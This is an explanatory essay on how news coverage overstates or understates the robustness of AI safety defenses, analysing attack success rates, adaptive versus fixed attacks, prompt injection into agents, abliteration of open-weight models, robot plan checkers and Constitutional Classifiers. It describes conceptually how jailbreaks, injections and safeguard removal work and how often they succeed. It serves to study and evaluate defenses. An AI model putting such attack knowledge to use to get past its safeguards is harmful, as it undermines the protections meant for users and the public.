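# How science journalism overstates the robustness of AI safety defenses

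## What a defense test measures and what a news report can add to it

A defense is a method for stopping people from making an AI system do what its developer or user does not want, such as explaining how to make a weapon or sending a user's private files to a stranger. Some defenses change how the model is trained. Others add a separate program around it, often a classifier, which is a second model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Researchers test a defense by attacking it and publish the result in a paper or company document. Journalists report some of these results to people who will never read the original. A test supports a claim about certain attacks under certain conditions, but the public sometimes receives it as a claim about safety in general.

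Most defenses address one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually concern content harmful to the public, while injections harm particular users, whose data an attacker may steal or delete. Injection matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. A user who asks the agent to summarize the inbox then unknowingly sets off the theft.

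### What the success rate counts

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to break it. It usually produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test questions, on which an attack achieves its goal. Studies differ in which of these they count, and this causes problems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the share of a model's responses under attack that violate the rules and compares it with the share that violate them without an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies count goals instead, so a request for help with a phishing site counts as a success for the attacker if any one of many tries works. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists another variant, in which the attacker achieves a goal if any of several different attacks works.

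There are several legitimate ways to count an attack's successes, but a reader needs to know which one produced the number. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamine an earlier study in which a new attack scored 89% and an established rival 31%. The experimenters had drawn 392 responses per question for the new attack and kept the most promising one, but had drawn only one response per question for the rival. An attack that works only 1% of the time on a question has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the difference in the number of tries could by itself account for much of the gap.

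Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the replies by three methods. For one family of attacks, a check for refusal words alone counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96%). A grading model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was counted only 4 (2.7%). Many replies neither refused nor helped. On one of the models, 31 of 50 only repeated the request in English. The 2.7% may not be the true figure, because nobody had checked the grading model against human judgments in that setting.

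### Who the attacker is

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, access and resources. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may see everything inside the model, only its output and the scores it gives to possible next words, or only the finished text, as an ordinary user does. They also assume the attacker has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation is needed to defeat it. A defense that holds against someone typing into a chat window may do nothing against someone with a copy of the model, so a success rate measured in one setting is not evidence about the other.

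Tests also differ in whether the attacker responds to the defense. A static attack is fixed in advance and stays the same whatever the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat the particular defense under test. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a developer who has seen the attacks can build a defense that stops those and little else. When Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A break is a later finding, like this one, that a defense fails at a rate well above the one first reported.

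Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that describes the developer's tests of the model, reports both kinds of test. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a fixed set of 1,804 injection attacks collected from its public competitions. In coding tasks, an attacker with 15 tries had a 0.3% chance of success. Gray Swan also used Shade, an attack program that improves with practice, against the same model. In coding tasks, 9.26% of Shade's individual attempts succeeded. Neither test included protection specific to injection. The tasks differed, so the ratio between the two figures is only a rough guide.

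Shade was not fully adaptive either. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1, so an attacker that practised on Fable 5.1 itself might have done better. But Anthropic calls the threat model "deliberately permissive", because real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact target, and repeated attempts raise their risk of detection.

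### Why a low rate is not protection

Suppose each try against a defended system has a 5% chance of success, and the outcome of one try doesn't affect the others. One try fails with probability 0.95. Two tries both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and 14 tries all fail with probability 0.95^14, or about 0.49. The chance that at least one of 14 tries succeeds is therefore about 51%. For 60 tries, it is about 95%. In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues apply this formula to a success rate of 1% per try and get about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 tries.

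This calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, and it can be far off, as it was in the Fable 5.1 tests. Shade made 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's probes switched on (programs that inspect what an agent reads and flag anything resembling an injected instruction), 2.05% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would break a scenario within 200 attempts about 98% of the time, or about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 18.

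The reason is that some scenarios are easier to break than others. In an extreme case, an attack might work half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate would still be 5%, but after 14 tries at each scenario the attacker would have broken 10% of them instead of the 51% expected if every scenario had the same 5% chance. Further tries would add almost nothing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting the chance of success vary between requests and by treating repeated tries at one request separately from tries at new ones. Sometimes the repeated tries are barely separate tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run of a hundred attempts that all sent the same text to a model set to answer the same way each time.

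An attacker who learns from failure, however, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that determined attackers with time to refine their methods would "likely achieve higher success rates" than its tests had found.

Even with these corrections, the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* opened with Gray Swan's attack success rates for that model: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. The formula would have predicted 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. Those estimates are too high, but a reader who saw only the 4.7% would have underestimated the risk from repeated attempts by much more, so The Decoder was right to print all three figures.

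Repeating a harmful request can get a model to answer it, even without an attack method. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in plain words. They recorded no successes under any of their three scoring methods when they took one response to each request. When they took a hundred, half of the requests had at least one harmful answer by the strictest method, and 42% did by their own informal reading.

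### Points, ratios and people

A writer can describe the same improvement in several ways. In the Fable 5.1 coding tests, the probes reduced the attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05%, a fall of 7.2 percentage points, or 78% in relative terms. They also reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 31 of 40 to 18 of 40, a fall of 32.5 percentage points but only 42% in relative terms. "Cuts attacks by 78%" and "still fails in 45% of scenarios" are both accurate. A relative fall reported alone is the least informative of these figures, because a drop from 0.9% to 0.2% is also a fall of 78%.

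Low rates can also change by chance. In the same tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off succeeded in 4 scenarios without the probes and 7 with them. This reflects roughly 12 successful attempts without the probes and 16 with them, out of 8,000, a difference too small to conclude that the probes did harm.

The success rates in these tests are shares of attempts, not of attackers. An attacker who fails can try again, so a 5% rate does not mean that 19 attackers in 20 fail. With prompt injection, one attacker can also reach many targets with a single message. If an email works on 1% of the agents that read it, sending it to a thousand such agents compromises ten on average. When Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, it said the figure was a percentage of the attacks the model encountered, with 100 attempts allowed per environment.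 It also warned that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

### The route from paper to reader

A claim about a defense often first appears in a preprint, a paper posted online before reviewers for a journal or conference have read it. Those reviewers seldom rerun the attacks. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (Smith, Nevarez and Zhu, 2020) traces the usual route of university research from the laboratory to the communications office, then to a news service, a newsroom and the public. The communications office writes a press release with the researchers, who usually get to proofread it. After that, according to the paper, the story goes through further rounds of interpretation with no safeguard against misreading.

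Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers in human-computer interaction, and all of them had concerns about at least one piece of coverage of their work. In one case, a university had removed a mistaken line about military funding from its website. A reporter called the researcher to check the line and published it even after being told it was wrong. The interviews include only the researchers' side and cannot show how common such errors are. Studies that measure exaggeration in press releases mostly cover health research.

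EurekAlert!, the best-known science news service, is a nonprofit platform that the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs for journalists and the public. Universities, journals, government agencies and corporations pay a fee to submit releases. The platform checks that each release meets its eligibility guidelines but does not rerun the experiment. A reporter may then call the researchers or an outside expert, or may work from the release alone. Finally, aggregator sites rewrite, summarize or repost material from papers, releases and other outlets, and their writers may never have seen the original test.

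With commercial AI models, the same company builds the defense, runs or commissions the test, and writes both the system card and the announcement that journalists work from. An outside tester such as Gray Swan adds a real but imperfect check. The Fable 5.1 card discloses that Gray Swan had mislabeled some runs in earlier cards as "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before answering. A news article that had copied the old label would stay wrong until an editor corrected it.

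### Six kinds of overstatement

An overstatement is a claim of wider or stronger protection than the reported test supports. The table gives an invented example of each of six kinds, all misreporting the Fable 5.1 injection tests. In the coding tests with probes, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of 40 scenarios.

| Kind | What the writer does | Invented example |
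|---|---|---|
| Dropping the threat model | Leaves out what the attacker knew, could access and could spend | "Fable 5.1 resists 98% of prompt injections." |
| Changing the denominator | Turns a share of attempts into a share of something else | "Only one hacker in fifty gets through." |
| Merging results from different systems | Gives one model or setting the figure for another | "Fable 5.1 lets through 0.39% of attacks." (Claude Opus 5 scored that.) |
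| Omitting the adaptive result | Quotes only the test with fixed attacks | "Attacks work 0.1% of the time." |
| Turning a reduction into prevention | Replaces "less often" with "stops" | "New probes stop prompt injection." |
| Presenting the authors' own test as settled fact | Leaves out who ran and published the test | "The probes cut successful attacks by 78%." |

One sentence can contain several of these overstatements, and some can occur even when every number is correct, as in the last example in the table.

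The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The article qualifies the headline by giving the number of scenarios and citing OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It also reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark. In the later Fable 5.1 card, the rate for the same model after 15 attempts is 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks and somewhat different test conditions. The browser result does not carry over to other uses such as coding, where Shade broke 11 of 40 test scenarios against Opus 5 with the probes on.

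VentureBeat reported separate results for each setting in its coverage of Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, the attack success rate was zero over 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A news report can start by attributing a claim to a company and, within a few lines, endorse the safeguards itself. SecurityWeek, citing Anthropic, reported that a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. (A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, though contests and companies set the exact bar differently.) In the next paragraph, the outlet said in its own voice that outside testers had failed to find critical bypasses, "underscoring the robustness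 of the safeguards". Nasr and colleagues hold that no test of this kind can prove a defense robust. At most, the test can fail to break the defense, and the value of that result depends on how hard the testers tried.

News reports can also understate a defense's robustness. The headline "Hackers beat Fable 5.1 in 45% of cases" would give the correct share of scenarios but still mislead readers by omitting the 200 attempts per scenario and the attacker's practice on the same tasks.

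## Papers compared with their press releases and news reports

Three publicized defenses, from Carnegie Mellon University, Binghamton University and the Australian science agency CSIRO, show where test results can become overstated before they reach readers. In all three cases, some of the overstatement came from the researchers themselves, in a paper's abstract, in its title and conclusion, or in a quotation for the press. Because these cases and the reports of broken safeguards discussed after them were hand-picked, they can show how coverage goes wrong but not how often.

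### "Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks"

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. People who want such a model to stop refusing harmful requests often use abliteration, which removes the internal signal behind the refusals and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that counted more than 8,600 public models with altered safety behavior, and proposes a defense that developers can add before releasing a model.

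To remove a model's refusals, an attacker first finds the refusal signal by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The defense rewrites a few low-impact neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large decoy signal unrelated to refusal. The comparison then picks up mostly the decoy, and removing it leaves the refusals in place. Building the defense takes 256 example prompts and about two minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the search for good settings.

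Muhamed and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Their attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers after the attacker alters it. With the standard attack, the rate was 85.1% on the undefended model and 1.8% on the defended one. With Heretic, a free program that automates the alteration, the rates were 88.7% and 18%. An adaptive attack, which repeats the comparison after each removal for up to eight rounds, reached 65% in its most successful round.

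The website Auton AI News covered the paper on September 16, 2026 (Voss, 2026). The page title, meant for search results and shared links, is *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*. The headline on the page itself describes a cut "to Under 10%", and a summary line in the page's code describes a cut in success rates of "over 85%". "Under 10%" is correct for the standard attack on all six model families in the main tests. The origin of the 85% is less clear, and several comparisons in the paper come near it.

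| Attack, model and version of the defense | Undefended | Defended | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, Llama 3, main version | 85.1% | 1.8% | 83.3 | 98% |
| Standard attack, Llama 3, eight-group version | 85.1% | 0.1% | 85.0 | over 99% |
| Standard attack, GLM-4, main version | 87.0% | 2.0% | 85.0 | 98% |
| Heretic, Llama 3, main version | 88.7% | 18.0% | 70.7 | 80% |
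| Adaptive attack, worst round, Llama 3, eight-group version | 73% | 65% | 8 | 11% |

(The eight-group version spreads its decoys over eight groups with different triggers, to hold up better against repeated attacks.)

Two comparisons show a fall of exactly 85 points, but one concerns GLM-4, which Voss never mentions, and the other appears only in an appendix. The number seems more likely to be the 85.1% success rate against the *undefended* model, misreported as the share of attacks the defense stops. If so, the title understates the result for the standard attack, where the relative fall was 98%. It greatly overstates the result for abliteration in general, since the relative fall was 80% against Heretic and 11% in the worst adaptive case.

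The title also changes the denominator from prompts to attacks. Muhamed and colleagues counted the prompts that an altered model answered. These are not separate attacks, because an attacker needs to alter a model only once and can then keep using the copy. Voss makes the same mistake in the body of the article, writing of the 65% that "roughly two in three attempts still succeed". At 65%, an attacker has a model that answers about two thirds of the harmful prompts in the test, and can rephrase the rest.

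Apart from this, the body of the article is much better than its title and includes details that someone who sees only the title in search results would miss. Voss gives the 65% figure three times, notes repeatedly that nobody outside the team has replicated the results, and mentions that the defense makes some models refuse harmless requests. In the last paragraph, Voss warns that for high-stakes uses the 65% matters more than the improvement over an undefended model. A reader who finishes the article knows more about who ran the tests than one who reads only the paper's abstract.

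The article's most serious omission comes from that abstract. Muhamed and colleagues compare the 65% with 58%, the best result among rival defenses that retrain the model, and Voss repeats the comparison. Neither the abstract nor the article gives the 73% that the same attack achieved with no defense. The defense therefore lowered the figure by 8 points, but a reader who has just seen 85% fall to 1.8% will probably assume a drop of about 20. A version of the defense with separately tuned settings did slightly worse than no defense, at 75%.

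The abstract also merges results from different systems. The 18% belongs to the main version of the defense and the 65% to the eight-group version, but the abstract calls both "DDO". Three automated judges scored the 18% result, and one scored the 65% result. The merging does little harm here, because the eight-group version scored 0.1% against the standard attack and 22.7% against Heretic. Still, no single version of the defense produced all three figures that Voss lists together (1.8%, 18% and 65%).

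One omitted result favors the defense. Muhamed and colleagues scored the altered models' ability to hold a conversation from 1 to 10. On the undefended model, the adaptive attack reached its 73% in the first round, and quality fell only from 7.89 to 7.47. On the defended model, the attacker needed five rounds to reach 65%, and quality fell from 7.67 to 6.17. The extra rounds take only about two minutes each, so the delay is trivial, but the loss of quality might deter some users.

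Voss also says little about the threat model. The attacker in the paper knows about the defense and can read and edit the weights, but does not retrain the model and has no copy from before the developer added the defense. Muhamed and colleagues leave out retraining because the cheap public tools don't need it. That is a sensible choice, but the results don't show whether the defense would stop an attacker who is willing to retrain. Undefended versions of Llama 3 and the other test models are already public, so the defense could only help with models that developers have yet to release. Voss does warn that attackers with fundamentally different methods may get around the decoys. In their appendix, Muhamed and colleagues describe the defense as "not a complete safety guarantee".

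Finally, Voss writes that the paper contains a mathematical bound explaining why the decoy "reliably misleads" the attacker. The bound is real, but it covers less than that. It limits the overlap between what the attacker removes and the true refusal signal, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that the attacker has hit part of the refusal signal exactly. In simplified notation,

overlap ≤ r / (d − s),

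where d is the strength of the weakest decoy the attacker would pick up, s is the strength of everything else in the attacker's comparison, and r is the part of s that belongs to refusal. The bound holds only if d is greater than s and the decoys are completely separate from refusal, which the real defense only approximates. With invented values of d = 10, s = 2 and r = 1, the overlap is at most 0.125, and the attack mostly misses. But suppose the attacker removes the strongest decoys and compares again, and d is now 3. The limit rises to 1, which is no limit at all. Muhamed and colleagues state that their analysis is no guarantee against an attacker who keeps re-estimating, and this is the attacker who reached 65%.

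### "Reasonably accurate"

Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction such as "wash the dishes" into a list of actions, and an attacker who tampers with the list can make the robot do damage. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense in which a separate language model checks the list and stops the robot if it finds a harmful step. In an October 2026 press release from Binghamton University, a researcher called the method "reasonably accurate", which is a more modest claim than the paper's subtitle, *Securing Robot Task Planning and Execution*.

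Harm can be difficult to detect when it is spread over several innocent-looking steps. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and, many actions later, use it to serve coffee. In the simplest version of the defense, the judge receives the whole plan and a full description of the home at once. PROTEA, the version that gives the paper its name, first removes objects from the description that are irrelevant to the plan. The judge then examines one action at a time, with a running record of what has changed in the room.

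Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless plans from a household simulator, wrote 91 harmful behaviors by hand, and inserted them into the plans, sometimes with five or more harmless actions between the harmful ones. They then tested six language models as the judge. They report recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

For three of the six judges, PROTEA gave worse results than the simple method. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 0.902 to 0.807 with GPT-4o-mini, from 0.963 to 0.754 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.929 to 0.689 with Grok-3-mini. With Grok-3-mini, false alarms rose from about 8 to about 45 for every 100 harmful plans caught. The judges had started flagging ordinary actions, such as the robot approaching a trash can or turning on a second light.

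The design may explain part of this. PROTEA rejects a plan as soon as the judge flags any action, so every action is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless actions, and each verdict were independent, PROTEA would reject about a third of harmless 20-action plans (1 − 0.98^20).

PROTEA helped the other three judges. Under the simple method, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught 79%, 53% and 51% of the harmful plans. Altaweel and colleagues report that PROTEA raised these shares substantially, though they show the gains only in a chart. In their discussion, they fairly conclude that no single approach suits every model. In the paper's conclusion, however, they summarize the mixed result as "Results demonstrate the effectiveness of PROTEA".

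"Reasonably accurate" fits PROTEA's results well enough when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. It caught 92% of harmful plans, and four in five alarms were correct. With Grok-3-mini it caught 95%, but nearly a third of the alarms were false. The phrase is cautious but too vague for a reader to learn that accuracy depends on the judge, or that the simpler method sometimes does better.

Precision also depends on how common harmful plans are, and in a real home they would be rare. If we assume, for illustration, that half the plans in the test were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures mean that PROTEA rejected about 43% of the harmless ones. A robot using PROTEA that received 1,000 plans, one of them sabotaged, would very probably catch the sabotage, but it would also stop for about 427 harmless plans. With the simple method it would stop for about 73, and a household would probably switch off either version.

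The test was also static. Altaweel and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot influence the judge, and nobody revised a harmful plan after seeing the judge reject it. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves rather than producing them by attacking a robot's planning model. The press release's example of harm is the loss of a belonging, the category in which the judges missed the most, although PROTEA did better on it than the simpler methods. In a demonstration included in the paper, a real robot throws a container of medicine in the trash. This shows that a robot can carry out a harmful plan, but it doesn't measure how well the defense stops one.

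### The "vaccine" of 2019

The paper and press release differ most sharply in a case from before chatbots. Researchers had known for several years that small changes to a picture, sometimes too small for a person to notice, could make an image classifier mislabel it. A common remedy was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on altered pictures so that it learns to label them correctly.

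In June 2019, CSIRO announced a defense of this type in a press release, *Researchers develop vaccine against attacks on machine learning*. Richard Nock, a co-author of the paper who led the machine learning group at CSIRO's Data61 division, said the new techniques "prevent adversarial attacks using a process similar to vaccination". He said that training on a small dose of distortion makes a model "more robust and immune". According to the release, the researchers had demonstrated that the techniques use the worst possible adversarial examples and "can therefore withstand very strong attacks".

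*Monge blunts Bayes: Hardness Results for Adversarial Training* (Cranko, Menon and colleagues, 2018) has almost the opposite emphasis. Its main aim is to show when an attacker is certain to win. The "hardness results" in the title are proofs that something is difficult or impossible.

They define defeat as follows. Take the best model that a developer could possibly train, knowing which alterations the attacker can make, and let the attacker choose the most damaging alteration for each picture. Call the model's average error, or loss, L. Let L₀ be the loss of a model that has learned nothing and always answers fifty-fifty. The attacker defeats the developer to within ε if

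L ≥ (1 − ε) L₀.

With ε = 0.1, for example, even the best-trained model does at most 10% better than blind guessing. Under the main theorem, this happens if, roughly, the attacker can make the two classes of pictures look sufficiently alike. No training method can then do better, whatever its computing power. L already assumes that the developer trains against the attack, so the theorem limits what "vaccination" itself can achieve.

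Cranko and colleagues also ran what they call "toy experiments". One used one-dimensional artificial data. The other used 100 images of the handwritten digit 1 and 100 of the digit 3, each only 8 by 8 pixels. They trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on altered images, then tested both on altered images at four strengths of attack. At a strength of 0.60, the attacker may change an image by up to 60% of the distance between an average 1 and an average 3. They scored the classifiers by log loss, which penalizes giving the right answer a low probability, so lower is better.

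| Strength of attack | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after training on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The "vaccine" improved the classifier's performance against the two weaker attacks and worsened it against the two stronger ones. A model that always answers fifty-fifty scores 0.69 on this measure with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms, so against the strongest attack the "vaccinated" classifier did either worse than that model or barely better, depending on the base. This result is consistent with the theory, which predicts that training will fail when an attacker has enough freedom to turn a 1 into something that looks like a 3. But it contradicts the statement that the techniques withstand very strong attacks.

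The paper does support a smaller claim. In the one-dimensional experiment, the worst results consistently came from training on clean data and testing on altered data, which Cranko and colleagues take as a sign that their method "may be useful" for robustness. Training on mildly altered digits also reduced the classifier's loss on ordinary digits from 0.03 to nearly zero. CSIRO could have reported both findings accurately in its press release, but wrote instead about stop signs, X-rays and self-driving cars. Readers had no reason to suspect that the image experiment involved 200 tiny images of two digits. The release does name the paper and link to it, so a reporter could have checked.

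Several outlets repeated the claim, with varying care. The science news site Phys.org posted the release as Chelvan (2019), *Researchers develop 'vaccine' against attacks on machine learning*, which opens by describing a "world-first set of techniques" and a "significant advancement". CSIRO also used "world-first" in an article on its own site, *Why we're vaccinating algorithms against adversarial attacks*. "World-first" is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Cranko and colleagues list dozens of earlier studies of adversarial training and claim novelty mainly for their theory. The aggregator SoS-VO changed "significant advancement" to "significant breakthrough" in its summary, *Researchers Develop 'Vaccine' Against Attacks on Machine Learning*.

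Two news outlets toned the claim down. Futurism attributed the announcement to a press release and wrote that the method makes a system harder to fool, although it also quoted the line about immunity. The most careful account is CIO's *'Vaccine' for machine learning models developed by CSIRO's Data61*, which draws on an interview with Nock and reports that the researchers had "formalised a technique" that makes models more robust. The interview may have led to more careful wording than Nock's quotation in the release, but one example is weak evidence for that.

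### Reports that make breaks sound worse

There is some evidence that news coverage exaggerates the failures of AI safeguards as readily as their successes, as we would expect if it simply favored whatever is most dramatic. In May 2026, The New York Times made a sweeping case against current safeguards in a report that also ran in The Star as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. The report describes the safeguards of many AI systems as "more like suggestions than barriers" and surprisingly easy to break.

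The leading example in the Times report is a study by researchers in Italy, who got AI systems to ignore their safety rules by putting requests into verse. The researchers had presented verse in late 2025 as a "universal" jailbreak. The Times reports that the method tricked 31 systems, although a critique of the study puts the number tested at 25. Neither number shows how often the method worked on each system. A method could succeed once on every system and fail on most requests, or it could succeed on nearly every request to a few systems and rarely on the others. "Universal" could suggest either, or that the method always works. Readers would need success rates for each system and each type of request to judge the claim, and the report gives none.

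The same problem affects the report's other examples. The security firm LayerX got past Claude's safeguards with a few plain sentences, and a university team in Sydney got a commercial model to produce a disinformation campaign. Each example proves that a break is possible, but "easy" is a claim about how much effort a typical attempt takes. The tests of Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier used prompt injection, a different attack from the ones in the Times report. A single injection seldom succeeded, but an attacker with a hundred attempts usually got through, so the safeguard made attacks harder without reliably preventing them.

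The report's claim about open models is better supported. It states that Heretic can remove a system's safeguards "with very little effort", and the 88.7% success rate that Muhamed and colleagues measured on undefended Llama 3 supports this. Their 200-trial runs took 30 to 60 minutes of automatic search on one graphics processor. But the result depends on the model. Heretic's success rate was 1.3% on a version of Llama 3 with RepBend, a defense that retrains the model, and above 80% on versions with two other retraining defenses.

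The Times also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who says that Claude's protections come in several layers and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." As an example, the report says Anthropic's monitoring uncovered a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. The example supports both sides, because the model's safeguards had not kept the hackers out but another layer caught them later. Three of the specialists who describe the weaknesses run security companies: Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan, Or Eshed of LayerX and Noam Schwartz of Alice. Such companies have a commercial reason to stress that safeguards are weak, just as developers have one to stress that they are strong. The report names the companies, so readers can allow for this. Fredrikson words his claim more carefully than the report does, saying that determined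 people can get past safeguards, "sometimes without significant effort".

In July 2026, the technology company Cisco tested whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would give out information about biological weapons. Its researchers got past the safeguards of all three within five turns of conversation. The headline of Constantin (2026), a report on The Next Web, begins "No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found" and continues "Attack success rates hit 88%." The first part is careful, but the number is less useful because the headline does not specify what it is a percentage of. "Hit" suggests the highest of several rates, but a hurried reader could take it as the usual one. Success in 88% of conversations with the weakest model would be a very different finding from 88% across all three.

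Constantin's subheading also cites biology experts who had judged some of ChatGPT's answers "dangerously accurate". Those answers went to real users who had asked about poisons and did not come from Cisco's tests, but readers could easily combine the two and conclude that Cisco had obtained dangerously accurate instructions 88% of the time. The subheading also mentions that Claude had blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak, which is the opposite kind of failure and would not appear in a count of successful attacks.

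Vivek (2026) went further in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*. According to the article's own summary, "persistent conversations" could push chatbots past their biological safety barriers. The word "easy" in the title is defensible, since five messages is not much persistence. "Recipes" is harder to defend because it implies complete instructions that someone could follow, while Constantin writes only of information about biological weapons. A test that counts how often a chatbot responds does not show whether its answers would actually help somebody make a weapon.

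The story also reached the Chinese financial news site 金融界, which published it as *三款主流AI，五轮诱导，可泄露生物武器危险信息* (2026) (roughly, "Three leading AIs can leak dangerous bioweapon information in five rounds of prompting"). The article credits a Chinese technology outlet that had relied on foreign media, and a note at the end says that an AI generated the text from third-party data. It still includes the condition missing from Vivek's headline, quoting the head of Cisco's AI threat research as saying that no model can fully protect itself against a *sufficiently persistent* user.

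## One defense followed from announcement to later tests

Cisco's tests concerned a danger that AI companies take seriously, which is that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. In February 2025, Anthropic announced a defense against this called Constitutional Classifiers. Few defenses have such a full public record. Anthropic published its own tests, held an open contest the same week, gave two governments access and described a successor system in January 2026. Readers can therefore compare what reporters wrote in the first days with what testers found over the following year.

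### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language about what a model may and may not discuss. For example, Claude may give a recipe for mustard, but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they turned such rules into a filter. They used a language model that lacked the usual refusal training to write both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. They then translated and reworded these examples, recast some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results.

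The input classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model replies. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate of wrongful refusals.

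### Two systems and two tests

Anthropic tested a prototype with people and an updated version with computer-generated prompts. Much of the later confusion comes from treating the two versions as one system.

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty for the prototype, and 183 actively participated over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An automated grader accepted an answer if it scored at least half as high as the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the participants' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One had seemed to, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software flaw that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. They fairly blamed the flaw rather than the classifier, but a real attacker could also have used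 it.

The updated version used smaller classifiers that needed less compute, and it covered fewer topics. Its attack success rate is the share of test prompts that produced a harmful answer.

| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 people, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | 10,000 synthetic prompts, fixed in advance |
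| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computation | High, but with no published figure | 23.7% |

The increase of 0.38 points is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. It is also small partly because the range of topics was narrower. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full list of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, far less than 44% but well above 0.38%.

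This wider version also beat the prototype on a sample of attacks from the bug bounty, which gives some support to Anthropic's statement that the newer system was about as robust. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be representative, because participants had aimed those attacks at the prototype.

The 86% figure doesn't measure how often jailbreaks usually work on Claude, because the researchers had discarded synthetic prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers to only about 14% of a random sample of queries from the bug bounty, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filter. With both of the prototype's classifiers on, the rate was 0.5%.

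### What reporters did with the two tests

The opening paragraph of Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), separates the two systems and mentions the prototype's "high overrefusal rates", but omits the 44% figure given in the paper. A short limitations section warns that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak" and that new techniques might defeat them, and it advises developers to use other defenses too. Anthropic also expected the few successful jailbreaks to take far more effort to find.

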